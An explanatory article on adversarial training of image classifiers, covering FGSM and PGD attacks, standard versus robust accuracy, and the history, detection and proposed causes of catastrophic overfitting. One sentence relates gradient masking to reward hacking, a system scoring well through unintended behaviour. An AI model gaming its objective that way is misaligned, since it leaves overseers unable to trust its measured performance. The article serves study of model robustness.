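# Catastrophic forgetting and catastrophic overfitting in adversarial training

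## What is adversarial training, and which two accuracies can it lose?

Adversarial training means training machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, on inputs altered to make the model fail. The aim is for the model to answer correctly even when someone tampers with its input. Researchers measure the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its accuracy under attack, and either can fall during training. The terms "catastrophic forgetting" and "catastrophic overfitting" have separate histories, although they sound like paired names for these two losses.

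*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of AI safety research on keeping systems in line with human intentions, groups adversarial training with methods that widen the range of training data. Most of the experiments, however, use small images and simple labels.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called weights. It takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a class, such as "panda". Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight or for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that value alone increased.

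An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such inputs in 2013, when they found them for the best image classifiers of the time. Some of the altered photographs looked identical to the originals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that many small changes add up to produce the effect. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of n pixels, and an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. If the weights have average size m, the output rises by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, and even a 28-by-28 image has 784. On a simple linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, this attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each shift was 0.25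 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and people can still read such digits easily.

### The min-max objective

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The perturbation δ is a list with one change for each pixel, and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. Most studies let S contain every δ in which no entry exceeds ε in absolute value, a condition written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. The inner maximum over δ is the loss under the most damaging perturbation in S.

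The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over pairs of inputs and labels from the data distribution 𝒟. The full distribution is unavailable, so in practice the average is over a training set. The outer minimum over θ is the search for weights that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum.

The perturbation δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, always belongs to S, so the worst-case loss on an image is at least as large as the loss on the unaltered image. Weights that brought the worst-case loss close to zero would therefore also work well on unaltered images, and in principle the objective does not require a trade-off between the two accuracies. In practice, networks finish training with a loss well above zero. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size either, so training relies on an attack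 that approximates it.

### One training step with FGSM and one with PGD

Take a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8 (papers write this as 8/255). The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

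The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's slope, so every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by the full budget. A pixel with the value 100 becomes 108 if brightening it raises the loss, and 92 if darkening it does. The training procedure then computes the gradient of the loss on the altered image with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The attack starts again on the next batch of images, using the new weights.

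Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, giving equal weight to each ordinary image and its altered copy. The network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% after this training, though the test used the same attack as the training.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single large step with several small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

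Here t counts the steps, α is the size of each step, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, starting from a random point inside the range. Suppose the random start puts our pixel at 103. If the slope stays positive, the pixel moves to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. The attack computes a new gradient at every step, so the pixel can reverse direction if the slope changes sign, which is impossible in FGSM because it takes only one step.

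The weight update takes the same form as before, with the PGD image in place of the FGSM image. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it is not obvious that this update lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. By this theorem, the gradient of a smooth function at the worst perturbation gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

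Adversarial training is called single-step when the examples come from one gradient step, as with FGSM, and multi-step when they come from several. Single-step training takes much less computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) pointed out in *Fast Is Better Than Free* that FGSM training needs one gradient for the perturbation and one for the weights, so an epoch (one pass through the training set) takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. PGD with seven steps needs seven gradients for the perturbation and one for the weights, four times as many in total as FGSM. On a single graphics card, they measured about 25 seconds per epoch for FGSM and 105 for seven-step PGD, which is close to that ratio.

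The single step is weaker because a gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, while FGSM uses that slope all the way to the edge of the budget. For the linear model of 3s and 7s this is exactly right, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deep networks it examined were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This nonlinearity matters less when ε is small, because the loss is then often straight enough for FGSM to land close to where PGD does, as Mądry and colleagues observed.

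PGD is also an approximation, though a better one. To test how good it is, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on individual test images from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, more damaging perturbations could still exist.

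### Standard accuracy and robust accuracy

Standard accuracy, also called clean or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, also called adversarial accuracy, is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Studies of adversarial training usually report both, according to *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024).

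Readers can interpret standard accuracy knowing little more than the dataset, but to interpret robust accuracy they also need to know the attack, its budget and whether the inputs came from the training or test data. The following figures from Mądry and colleagues are all for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, evaluated on the same test images, with a budget of 8 for every attack.

| Input to the network | Accuracy |
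|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training only | 86.0% |

In the last two rows, the attacker cannot inspect the network and works on a substitute. Someone who quoted only the bottom figure could claim that attacks hardly affect this network, even though the 20-step attack defeats it more than half the time. Each figure is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation, since a stronger attack may find a damaging perturbation that a weaker one missed. Accuracy can even rise under one attack while it falls under another. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a network whose accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% while its accuracy under PGD fell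 from 40.1% to zero.

The budget matters just as much. Wong and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it with PGD at two budgets on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. It classified 97.66% of the digits correctly at ε = 0.1 and 89.90% at ε = 0.3. Accuracy figures stop being meaningful once the budget exceeds 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can recognise. Mądry and colleagues criticised an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with FGSM as the only attack. Budgets are also hard to compare across datasets, because the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on the same scale, a tenth of the usual MNIST budget.

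A network can resist attacks on the images it trained on and still be easy to fool on new ones. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) cites a 2018 finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robust accuracy reached almost 100% on training data but was far lower on test data. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) shows a similar gap for PGD training on CIFAR-10. Saying that a model "lost its robustness" can therefore mean either that attacks now succeed even on the training images or only that the defence fails to carry over to new images.

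### Forgetting and overfitting in their older senses

Catastrophic forgetting is a much older term than adversarial training. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on seventeen addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them properly. They then trained it on seventeen problems involving the number two. After one round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. It got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in networks that modelled how people recognise items they have studied.

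The definition of catastrophic forgetting has stayed close to those experiments. *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting* (Bell and Lawrence, 2021), which cites both studies, describes it as the case where training on a new task degrades performance on tasks learned before. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) describes it in terms of one task followed by a second. If a network learns task A and then trains only on task B, the loss for B determines every change to the weights. The network uses the same weights to answer A, and no term in the loss for B penalises changes that ruin those answers. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two lists of word pairs at the same time, it learned both easily. So catastrophic forgetting in its original sense involves a sequence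 in which the network first learns A and later training leaves A out.

In ordinary overfitting, a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new data, so its accuracy on the training set keeps rising while its accuracy on test data stalls or falls. This can happen even when the model trains on only one task.

### The proposed pairing

Each term might name the loss of one of the two accuracies. Catastrophic forgetting would be the loss of standard accuracy, where a network trained on altered images becomes less accurate on ordinary ones, much as the 1989 network lost its first set of sums. Catastrophic overfitting would be the loss of robust accuracy, because the network adapts too closely to the attack it trains on and has no defence against others. The literature clearly supports part of this scheme, since Wong and colleagues used "catastrophic overfitting"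 for a sudden fall to zero in accuracy under PGD.

It is less certain whether researchers use the terms "catastrophic forgetting" and "catastrophic overfitting" as the scheme assumes. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) lists the known difficulties of adversarial training and describes the tension between standard and robust accuracy as a trade-off. Other work does use the word "forgetting". For instance, *Exploring The Forgetting in Adversarial Training* proposes a way to reduce forgetting between earlier and later stages of training. But the word alone does not identify what the network has lost. Whether researchers' usage fits the scheme depends on which accuracy they measured when they wrote "forgetting" or "overfitting".

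The other question is whether the losses have a common cause. Surveying how papers use the terms cannot answer it, because one process in the network could cause losses with different names, and one name could cover several processes. Answering it requires experiments that test, for example, whether the two accuracies fall at the same moment in training and whether a remedy for one loss also prevents the other.

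## What is catastrophic overfitting, and who named it?

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robust accuracy during adversarial training with a weak attack. Wong and colleagues introduced the name in 2020, in the paper that revived FGSM training, to describe runs in which accuracy under PGD "suddenly and drastically drops to 0%" on the training data. Such a network has fitted itself too closely to the training attack rather than to the training images. Because the drop occurs on the training data, it is more than a failure to carry robustness over to new images.

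### The FGSM experiments behind the name

By 2020 most researchers had dismissed FGSM training because the networks it produced were not robust to PGD attacks. Wong and colleagues suspected that the cause was the starting point of the FGSM attack. "Free" adversarial training, a 2019 method, also took single steps of full size, yet its networks were robust. It started each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, while FGSM started from the unaltered image. Wong and colleagues therefore gave FGSM a random start and a projection back into the permitted range, as in PGD, but kept the single step.

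The researchers tested several versions on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Each full run lasted 30 epochs, and the results are averages over three runs. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps of size 2/255, run on each image from ten random starting points.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
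| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |

A step of 16/255 is twice the budget, so it moves a pixel to the edge of the permitted range wherever the pixel started. FGSM without a random start also moves pixels to the edge. Wong and colleagues suspected that this lack of variety in the training examples contributed to the collapse, though later work has proposed other explanations.

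The early-stopped runs show that the networks had some robustness before they lost it. FGSM training without a random start produced a network that withstood PGD on 38.86% of images, and further training with the same method reduced that figure to zero.

### What happens to standard accuracy

Both collapsed networks classify more than 85% of ordinary images correctly, so high standard accuracy is no evidence that a network is still robust. In the table, standard accuracy is 14 percentage points higher with the collapse (85.18%) than with early stopping (71.14%), but some of the difference probably comes from how long the networks trained. The early-stopped network trained for only about two thirds as long and missed the last part of the schedule, in which the training procedure makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights.

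A fairer comparison is between two full-length runs. FGSM training with a random start and a step of 8/255 reached 85.32% standard accuracy, almost the same as FGSM training without a random start, so testing on ordinary images alone would not have distinguished the two networks. Under a PGD attack, the first network's accuracy was 44.01% and the second's was zero.

These figures describe networks at the end of training, but standard accuracy behaves differently at the moment of collapse. In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) followed a run of FGSM training with a random start in which accuracy under PGD fell to zero during epoch 64. They found that when a collapse occurs, accuracy on the unaltered training images also drops sharply, while accuracy on the FGSM versions of those images jumps. They inferred that the network had been learning features that helped with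 both ordinary and attacked images, but at the collapse began to fit information carried by the perturbations, which hurt its performance on ordinary images.

Li, Wu and colleagues did not discuss whether this dip lasts, but their results indicate it does not. The table below compares the checkpoint that had the best robust accuracy on validation images (held out to monitor training) with the average of the last five epochs. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of small images with 100 classes.

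| Dataset | Standard accuracy, best checkpoint | Standard accuracy, end of training | Accuracy under PGD, best checkpoint | Accuracy under PGD, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.13% | 89.93% | 39.95% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.54% | 46.46% | 17.84% | 0.00% |

The dip was on training images, so these figures measure different things. But a network that classifies almost 90% of new images correctly is very unlikely to be failing on its training images. Most likely, standard accuracy falls at the onset and then recovers, while robust accuracy stays at zero.

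The collapse's own contribution to the later rise is harder to judge because the training schedule cut the size of the weight changes tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, which often improves accuracy. A network trained on ten-step PGD examples under the same schedule finished with 82.92% standard accuracy and 42.51% under PGD. The collapsed network therefore ended up about seven percentage points more accurate on ordinary images than a network that had kept much of its robustness. In these experiments, catastrophic overfitting causes a lasting loss of accuracy only on adversarial examples.

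### A definition for other attacks

The original definition mentions PGD, but another strong attack could reveal the same failure. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) gave a more general definition in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Suppose a researcher trains a network with attack A and evaluates it with a stronger attack B. Catastrophic overfitting has occurred if, after a certain epoch, accuracy under A suddenly rises and accuracy under B suddenly falls, on both the training and test images. The rise under A helps distinguish this from a general training failure, in which both accuracies would fall.

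Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used the general definition to identify a second case, in which attack A was a one-step version of DeepFool. DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between two classes lies and moves the image just past it. The size of its perturbation therefore depends on the image's estimated distance from the boundary, whereas FGSM uses the same step size for every image. With a budget of 8/255, networks trained on one-step DeepFool examples also lost all their accuracy under PGD, while their accuracy under DeepFool rose. They did not collapse with a budget of 6/255.

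The DeepFool collapse was much slower than the FGSM collapse. Under DeepFool training, accuracy against PGD began to decline around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. The FGSM run collapsed at about epoch 13. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli restarted that run from epoch 12 and measured it batch by batch, with 196 batches in each epoch. The network stayed robust for the first 140 batches and had lost all its accuracy against PGD by batch 392, so the collapse took little more than one epoch.

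A decline over almost thirty epochs is not very sudden, and the two collapsed networks also differed. After the FGSM collapse, small perturbations along the attack direction fooled the network more often than large ones. After the DeepFool collapse, large perturbations still did more damage, but the attack was now producing smaller ones. The shared pattern of rising and falling accuracies does not by itself show that the two collapses have the same mechanism.

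Later definitions are essentially the same. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, state explicitly that the network first gains "non-trivial robustness" and then becomes vulnerable within a few iterations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the term for single-step training that leaves a network vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

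None of these definitions specifies when the collapse should happen, and the timing varies widely. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Plain FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 30, and FGSM with a random start at around epoch 180. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, ran training with a random start 25 times with different random seeds. Each run was planned for 100 epochs, and all of them collapsed before epoch 70.

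A random start can therefore delay the collapse without preventing it. Wong and colleagues got their best FGSM result with a step of 10/255, but the same step led to collapse when Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs on a different schedule. At the same budget of 8/255, they found that any step larger than the budget led to collapse. A report that a method avoids catastrophic overfitting is hard to interpret without the budget, step size, schedule and number of epochs.

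### Earlier descriptions under other names

Researchers noticed the underlying problem before it had this name. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a single-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely. The network resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues then examined why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

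They pointed out that single-step training can reach a very low loss in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no permitted perturbation does much damage. Or it may reach what they called a degenerate minimum, where the single-step attack has stopped working although damaging perturbations still exist:

$$L(\theta,\, x_{\text{adv}},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

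The symbol ≪ means "much smaller than". The left-hand side is the loss on the single-step example. Training reduces only this loss, so the right-hand side, the inner maximum of the min-max objective, can remain large. The attack uses the network's own gradient, so a change to the weights can lower the training loss simply by making the gradient misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues compared it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend.

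Their measurements on the ImageNet network supported this account. They compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network, at 0.17 against 0.10, so the loss had not just become flat around each image, which would have left the attack with little slope to follow.

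Attacks computed on other networks gave further evidence. Single-step perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, but perturbations computed on a different, undefended network raised it to 36.3%. An attacker who can inspect a network should normally do more damage than one who works on a substitute, as was the case with the PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues tested. The adversarially trained network's perturbations were also less effective against an undefended network, where they produced an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from another undefended network. Training had weakened the single-step perturbations computed on the network in general, which is why Tramèr and colleagues thought the problem could be "more subtle" than simple overfitting to one kind of example.

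They described much the same end state as catastrophic overfitting, but they studied finished networks and did not report a moment at which robustness disappeared. They also proposed a single-step attack that first moves a small random distance away from the image. When Wong and colleagues later used this attack to train ten networks on MNIST, average robust accuracy was 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points. The spread was this wide because some networks kept much of their robustness while others ended with little or none.

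The timing became clearer in 2020. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that early in single-step training, FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does, and that a large gap opens later, when gradient masking sets in. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, located the change using a simple ratio:

$$R_{\varepsilon} = \frac{\text{loss on attacked images}}{\text{loss on the same images, unaltered}}$$

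A working attack raises the loss, so the ratio of the loss on adversarial images to the loss on the originals should be above 1. In single-step training on MNIST, the ratio first rose and then fell rapidly, dropping below 1 after about 2,000 training steps. From then on, the "adversarial" images were easier for the network than the originals, and training on them could no longer make it resistant to attacks. With multi-step training, the ratio rose and then levelled off.

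Vivek and Babu called this over-fitting. To test that description, they generated attacked images with a separate, ordinarily trained network, so that changes in the network under study could not weaken the attacks. The studied network's loss on these images began to rise when the ratio began to fall. Their paper appeared at almost the same time as that of Wong and colleagues and does not use the phrase "catastrophic overfitting", but Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli identify the two failures as the same.

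### Detecting a collapse during training

Neither standard accuracy nor accuracy under FGSM reliably reveals catastrophic overfitting, since a collapsed network can do well on both. The most direct check is to run a stronger attack periodically. Wong and colleagues attacked a single batch of 128 training images with five-step PGD at the end of each epoch, and stopped training if accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. One batch is enough because the collapse is large and affects training images as well as new ones. The check adds about five gradient computations to an epoch of FGSM training, which already involves almost 800 at this batch size.

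Li, Wu and colleagues looked for signs of the collapse in the network's gradients. They tracked the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, separately for each image in a fixed batch of 256. Gradients that point in different directions cancel out when averaged, so their average can be small even when the individual gradients are large. The researchers therefore averaged the lengths of the gradients instead. The average length stayed almost constant for much of the run, then rose sharply as accuracy under PGD fell.

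Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the pixels, and found that it also increased sharply. But their batch-by-batch measurements show that the rapid growth came after accuracy under PGD had reached zero. This suggests that the pixel gradient can be used to confirm a collapse but not to predict it.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, found a signal in the shape of the perturbations. Their attack, called Frank-Wolfe, computes an FGSM perturbation at each step and takes a weighted average of the results. If a pixel's slope keeps the same sign throughout, the pixel moves by the full budget. If the sign changes, the steps partly cancel. The researchers measured this with the distortion ratio:

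$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}$$

The numerator is the straight-line length of the perturbation, and d is the number of pixel values. The ratio is 1 when every pixel value moves by the full budget. If an attack has two equally weighted steps and the slope changes sign for half of the pixel values, the steps cancel for those values and the ratio falls to √0.5, or about 0.71. A low ratio indicates that the gradient changes direction within the budget, which is when a single step becomes unreliable.

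Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a network with FGSM for 30 epochs. Its robustness peaked at epoch 15, when the ratio was high, and began to collapse around epoch 23, when the ratio started to shift towards low values. A two-step attack was enough to reveal the change, even though it fooled the network only 16% of the time. The usual PGD check can reveal a problem only if it fools the network, whereas this method depends only on the size of the perturbation.

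Another way to detect catastrophic overfitting is to compare the network's outputs for the FGSM and PGD versions of an image. Xie and colleagues found that the distance between these outputs grew rapidly at the onset of catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, but the effect was less clear on MNIST. The method also requires a PGD attack, so it has little advantage over measuring accuracy.

Most of these signals appear during or after the collapse. One possible exception comes from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, which applies the idea behind Vivek and Babu's ratio to individual images. It counts "abnormal adversarial examples", those on which the attack lowers the loss. Their number changes sharply when the collapse begins, but a few are present earlier, while the network still seems robust.

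### Collapses that reverse themselves

Checking once per epoch can miss a short collapse that begins and ends between two checks. Li, Jana and colleagues compared two 30-epoch runs of FGSM training with a random start. One collapsed at around epoch 26 and never recovered. The other seemed to have avoided the problem, but when they measured test accuracy every ten batches over the last five epochs, they found that its robust accuracy had also dropped suddenly, then recovered within a few batches.

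They concluded that a random start works mainly by helping the network recover from a collapse. During a collapse, the gradient at the unaltered image is misleading, but the gradient at a random point nearby may still lead to a damaging perturbation, and training on that perturbation can restore the network's robustness. A random start does not always find a useful direction, which would explain why long runs eventually collapse permanently.

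Two contrasting runs are weak evidence for this, so Li, Jana and colleagues also intervened in training. They removed the random start and monitored accuracy under PGD on validation images. Whenever accuracy dropped suddenly, they switched to PGD training for a few batches, then returned to plain FGSM. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and remained robust. A comparison run with a random start and no PGD collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This shows that recovery can keep FGSM training going, but not that a random start works for the same reason. Collapses became much rarer when they combined the random start with the PGD batches, so the random start seems to prevent some collapses as well as help reverse them.

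In the final version of their method, they checked accuracy on a randomly chosen validation batch every 20 batches. If it had fallen by more than ten percentage points since the last check, they trained with PGD for 20 batches. Checking this often can catch many collapses that a test at the end of each epoch would miss.

A network might appear to recover only because it had adapted to PGD, as it had earlier adapted to FGSM. To check this, Li, Jana and colleagues tested a network with four attacks immediately after it recovered. Its accuracy was 40.22% under ten-step PGD and 39.41% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. It was 41.05% under C&W and 38.68% under FAB, two attacks that work differently from PGD. These similar results suggest that the recovered robustness was real. An ordinary network with no robustness would need far more than a few batches of PGD training to reach these levels,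 so Li, Jana and colleagues regarded a collapsed network as fundamentally different from one that had never been robust.

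## Why does single-step training suddenly lose its robustness?

Single-step training fails when its attack no longer finds the perturbations that fool the network. A constructed example shows how this can happen. Take one image and the direction in which FGSM would move it. Let s be the fraction of the budget used, so that s = 0 is the unaltered image and s = 1 is the full FGSM perturbation. Suppose the loss along this line is

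$$L(s) = 0.1 + 8s(1-s)$$

Classifiers usually train with the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With no perturbation (s = 0), the loss is 0.1, so p is about 0.90. The slope there is 8, and if the loss kept rising at that rate, it would reach 8.1 at the edge of the budget (s = 1). FGSM relies on that slope and goes straight to the edge, where the loss is back to 0.1. PGD, in steps of a quarter of the budget, reaches a loss of 1.6 at s = 0.25 and 2.1 at s = 0.5, where the curve is level and the attack stops. There p is only about 0.12, so the network probably chooses another class.

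This is a small-scale version of the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. The loss on the FGSM image, at s = 1, is already low, so training on that image does almost nothing to correct the error in the middle of the line.

Real networks develop humps of this kind. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), researchers provoked a collapse by raising the FGSM step to 14/255. In the group of images that collapsed first, the loss was highest in the middle of the budget. They also sorted CIFAR-10 images into groups by the size of the loss gradient and trained networks on each group separately. As they increased the step, the networks trained on the large-gradient groups collapsed first. Explanations of catastrophic overfitting differ mainly over why the hump appears.

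### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion measured how nearly this holds. They compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

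Here η is a random perturbation within the budget. This quantity, the gradient alignment, is 1 if the gradient has the same direction at both points and about 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 that collapsed around epoch 23, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Before that epoch, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM.

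Since alignment and robustness fell together, either could have caused the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore intervened by adding a penalty for low alignment, which they called GradAlign, to the training loss:

$$L(\theta,\, x_{\text{adv}},\, y) + \lambda\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse at any budget tested, including 32/255, or in a test lasting 200 epochs. Its standard accuracy matched that of ten-step PGD training. The penalty makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM because it requires differentiating a gradient.

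A random start delays the collapse, and Wong and colleagues suggested that it does so by adding variety to the perturbations. In the same experiments, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel of the finished perturbation pushed to the edge of the budget to reduce that variety. The resulting network withstood PGD on 50.64% of test images, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and zero for FGSM training. So a lack of variety does not by itself cause the collapse.

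They proposed instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Some pixels start on one side of the range and move towards the other, so they do not end at the edge. For a step of size α, the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, this comes to about 7/255. A step of 16/255 gives 8/255, the same as plain FGSM, and led to collapse in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A straight line approximates the loss better over a shorter distance, so shorter perturbations should keep FGSM accurate. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD without a random start, almost the same as the 45.60% with one, although both runs used early stopping.

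Perturbation length was not decisive either. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds random noise of up to twice the budget to the image and then takes a full FGSM step. Unlike earlier methods, it does not bring the result back within the budget. If the direction of the step is unrelated to the noise, the typical change per pixel value is about 12/255 for a budget of 8/255. These perturbations are longer than those of plain FGSM, yet N-FGSM did not collapse at the budgets tested. Weaker noise, however, did allow collapses at larger budgets.

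De Jorge and colleagues then plotted the loss around images at the end of training. The loss was distorted after training with plain FGSM or FGSM with a random start, but about as smooth after N-FGSM as after GradAlign. Strong noise therefore seems to work by keeping the loss close to linear, which fits the linearity account better than a simple rule about perturbation length.

It is easiest to see how a network becomes non-linear in a very small one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single layer of four filters, each of which scans the image for one pattern, and its robustness collapsed at a budget of 10/255. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a comparable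 filter in deep networks.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved copies of a network many times within each epoch of plain FGSM training and compared the directions of its FGSM and PGD perturbations. Their cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD dropped only after that. The FGSM attack therefore begins to point in the wrong direction before robustness disappears. Earlier studies that measured once per epoch could not show which change came first.

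The linearity account explains well why FGSM stops working, but not why a network that was nearly linear for twenty epochs stops being so. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed only that networks start out nearly linear. They proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 for very wide single-layer networks with random weights.

### Training only on full-size perturbations

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* that the collapse comes from always using the full budget, because the network never trains on smaller perturbations in the same direction. They measured the damage with what they called distortion. Among the images that a network classifies correctly at both s = 0 and s = 1, distortion is the share that it misclassifies somewhere in between. The image in the constructed example would count as distorted. In practice,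 they checked 100 points along each line.

In a 200-epoch run of FGSM training with a random start, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD fell. It vanished at about epoch 45, and the network regained its robustness. Distortion returned after about epoch 71, and the network never recovered. Multi-step training showed no distortion at any point. The timing matches closely, but the two measurements overlap. An image on which PGD fools the network and FGSM does not is already close to fitting the definition of distortion, so measuring a rise in distortion is close to measuring the collapse itself.

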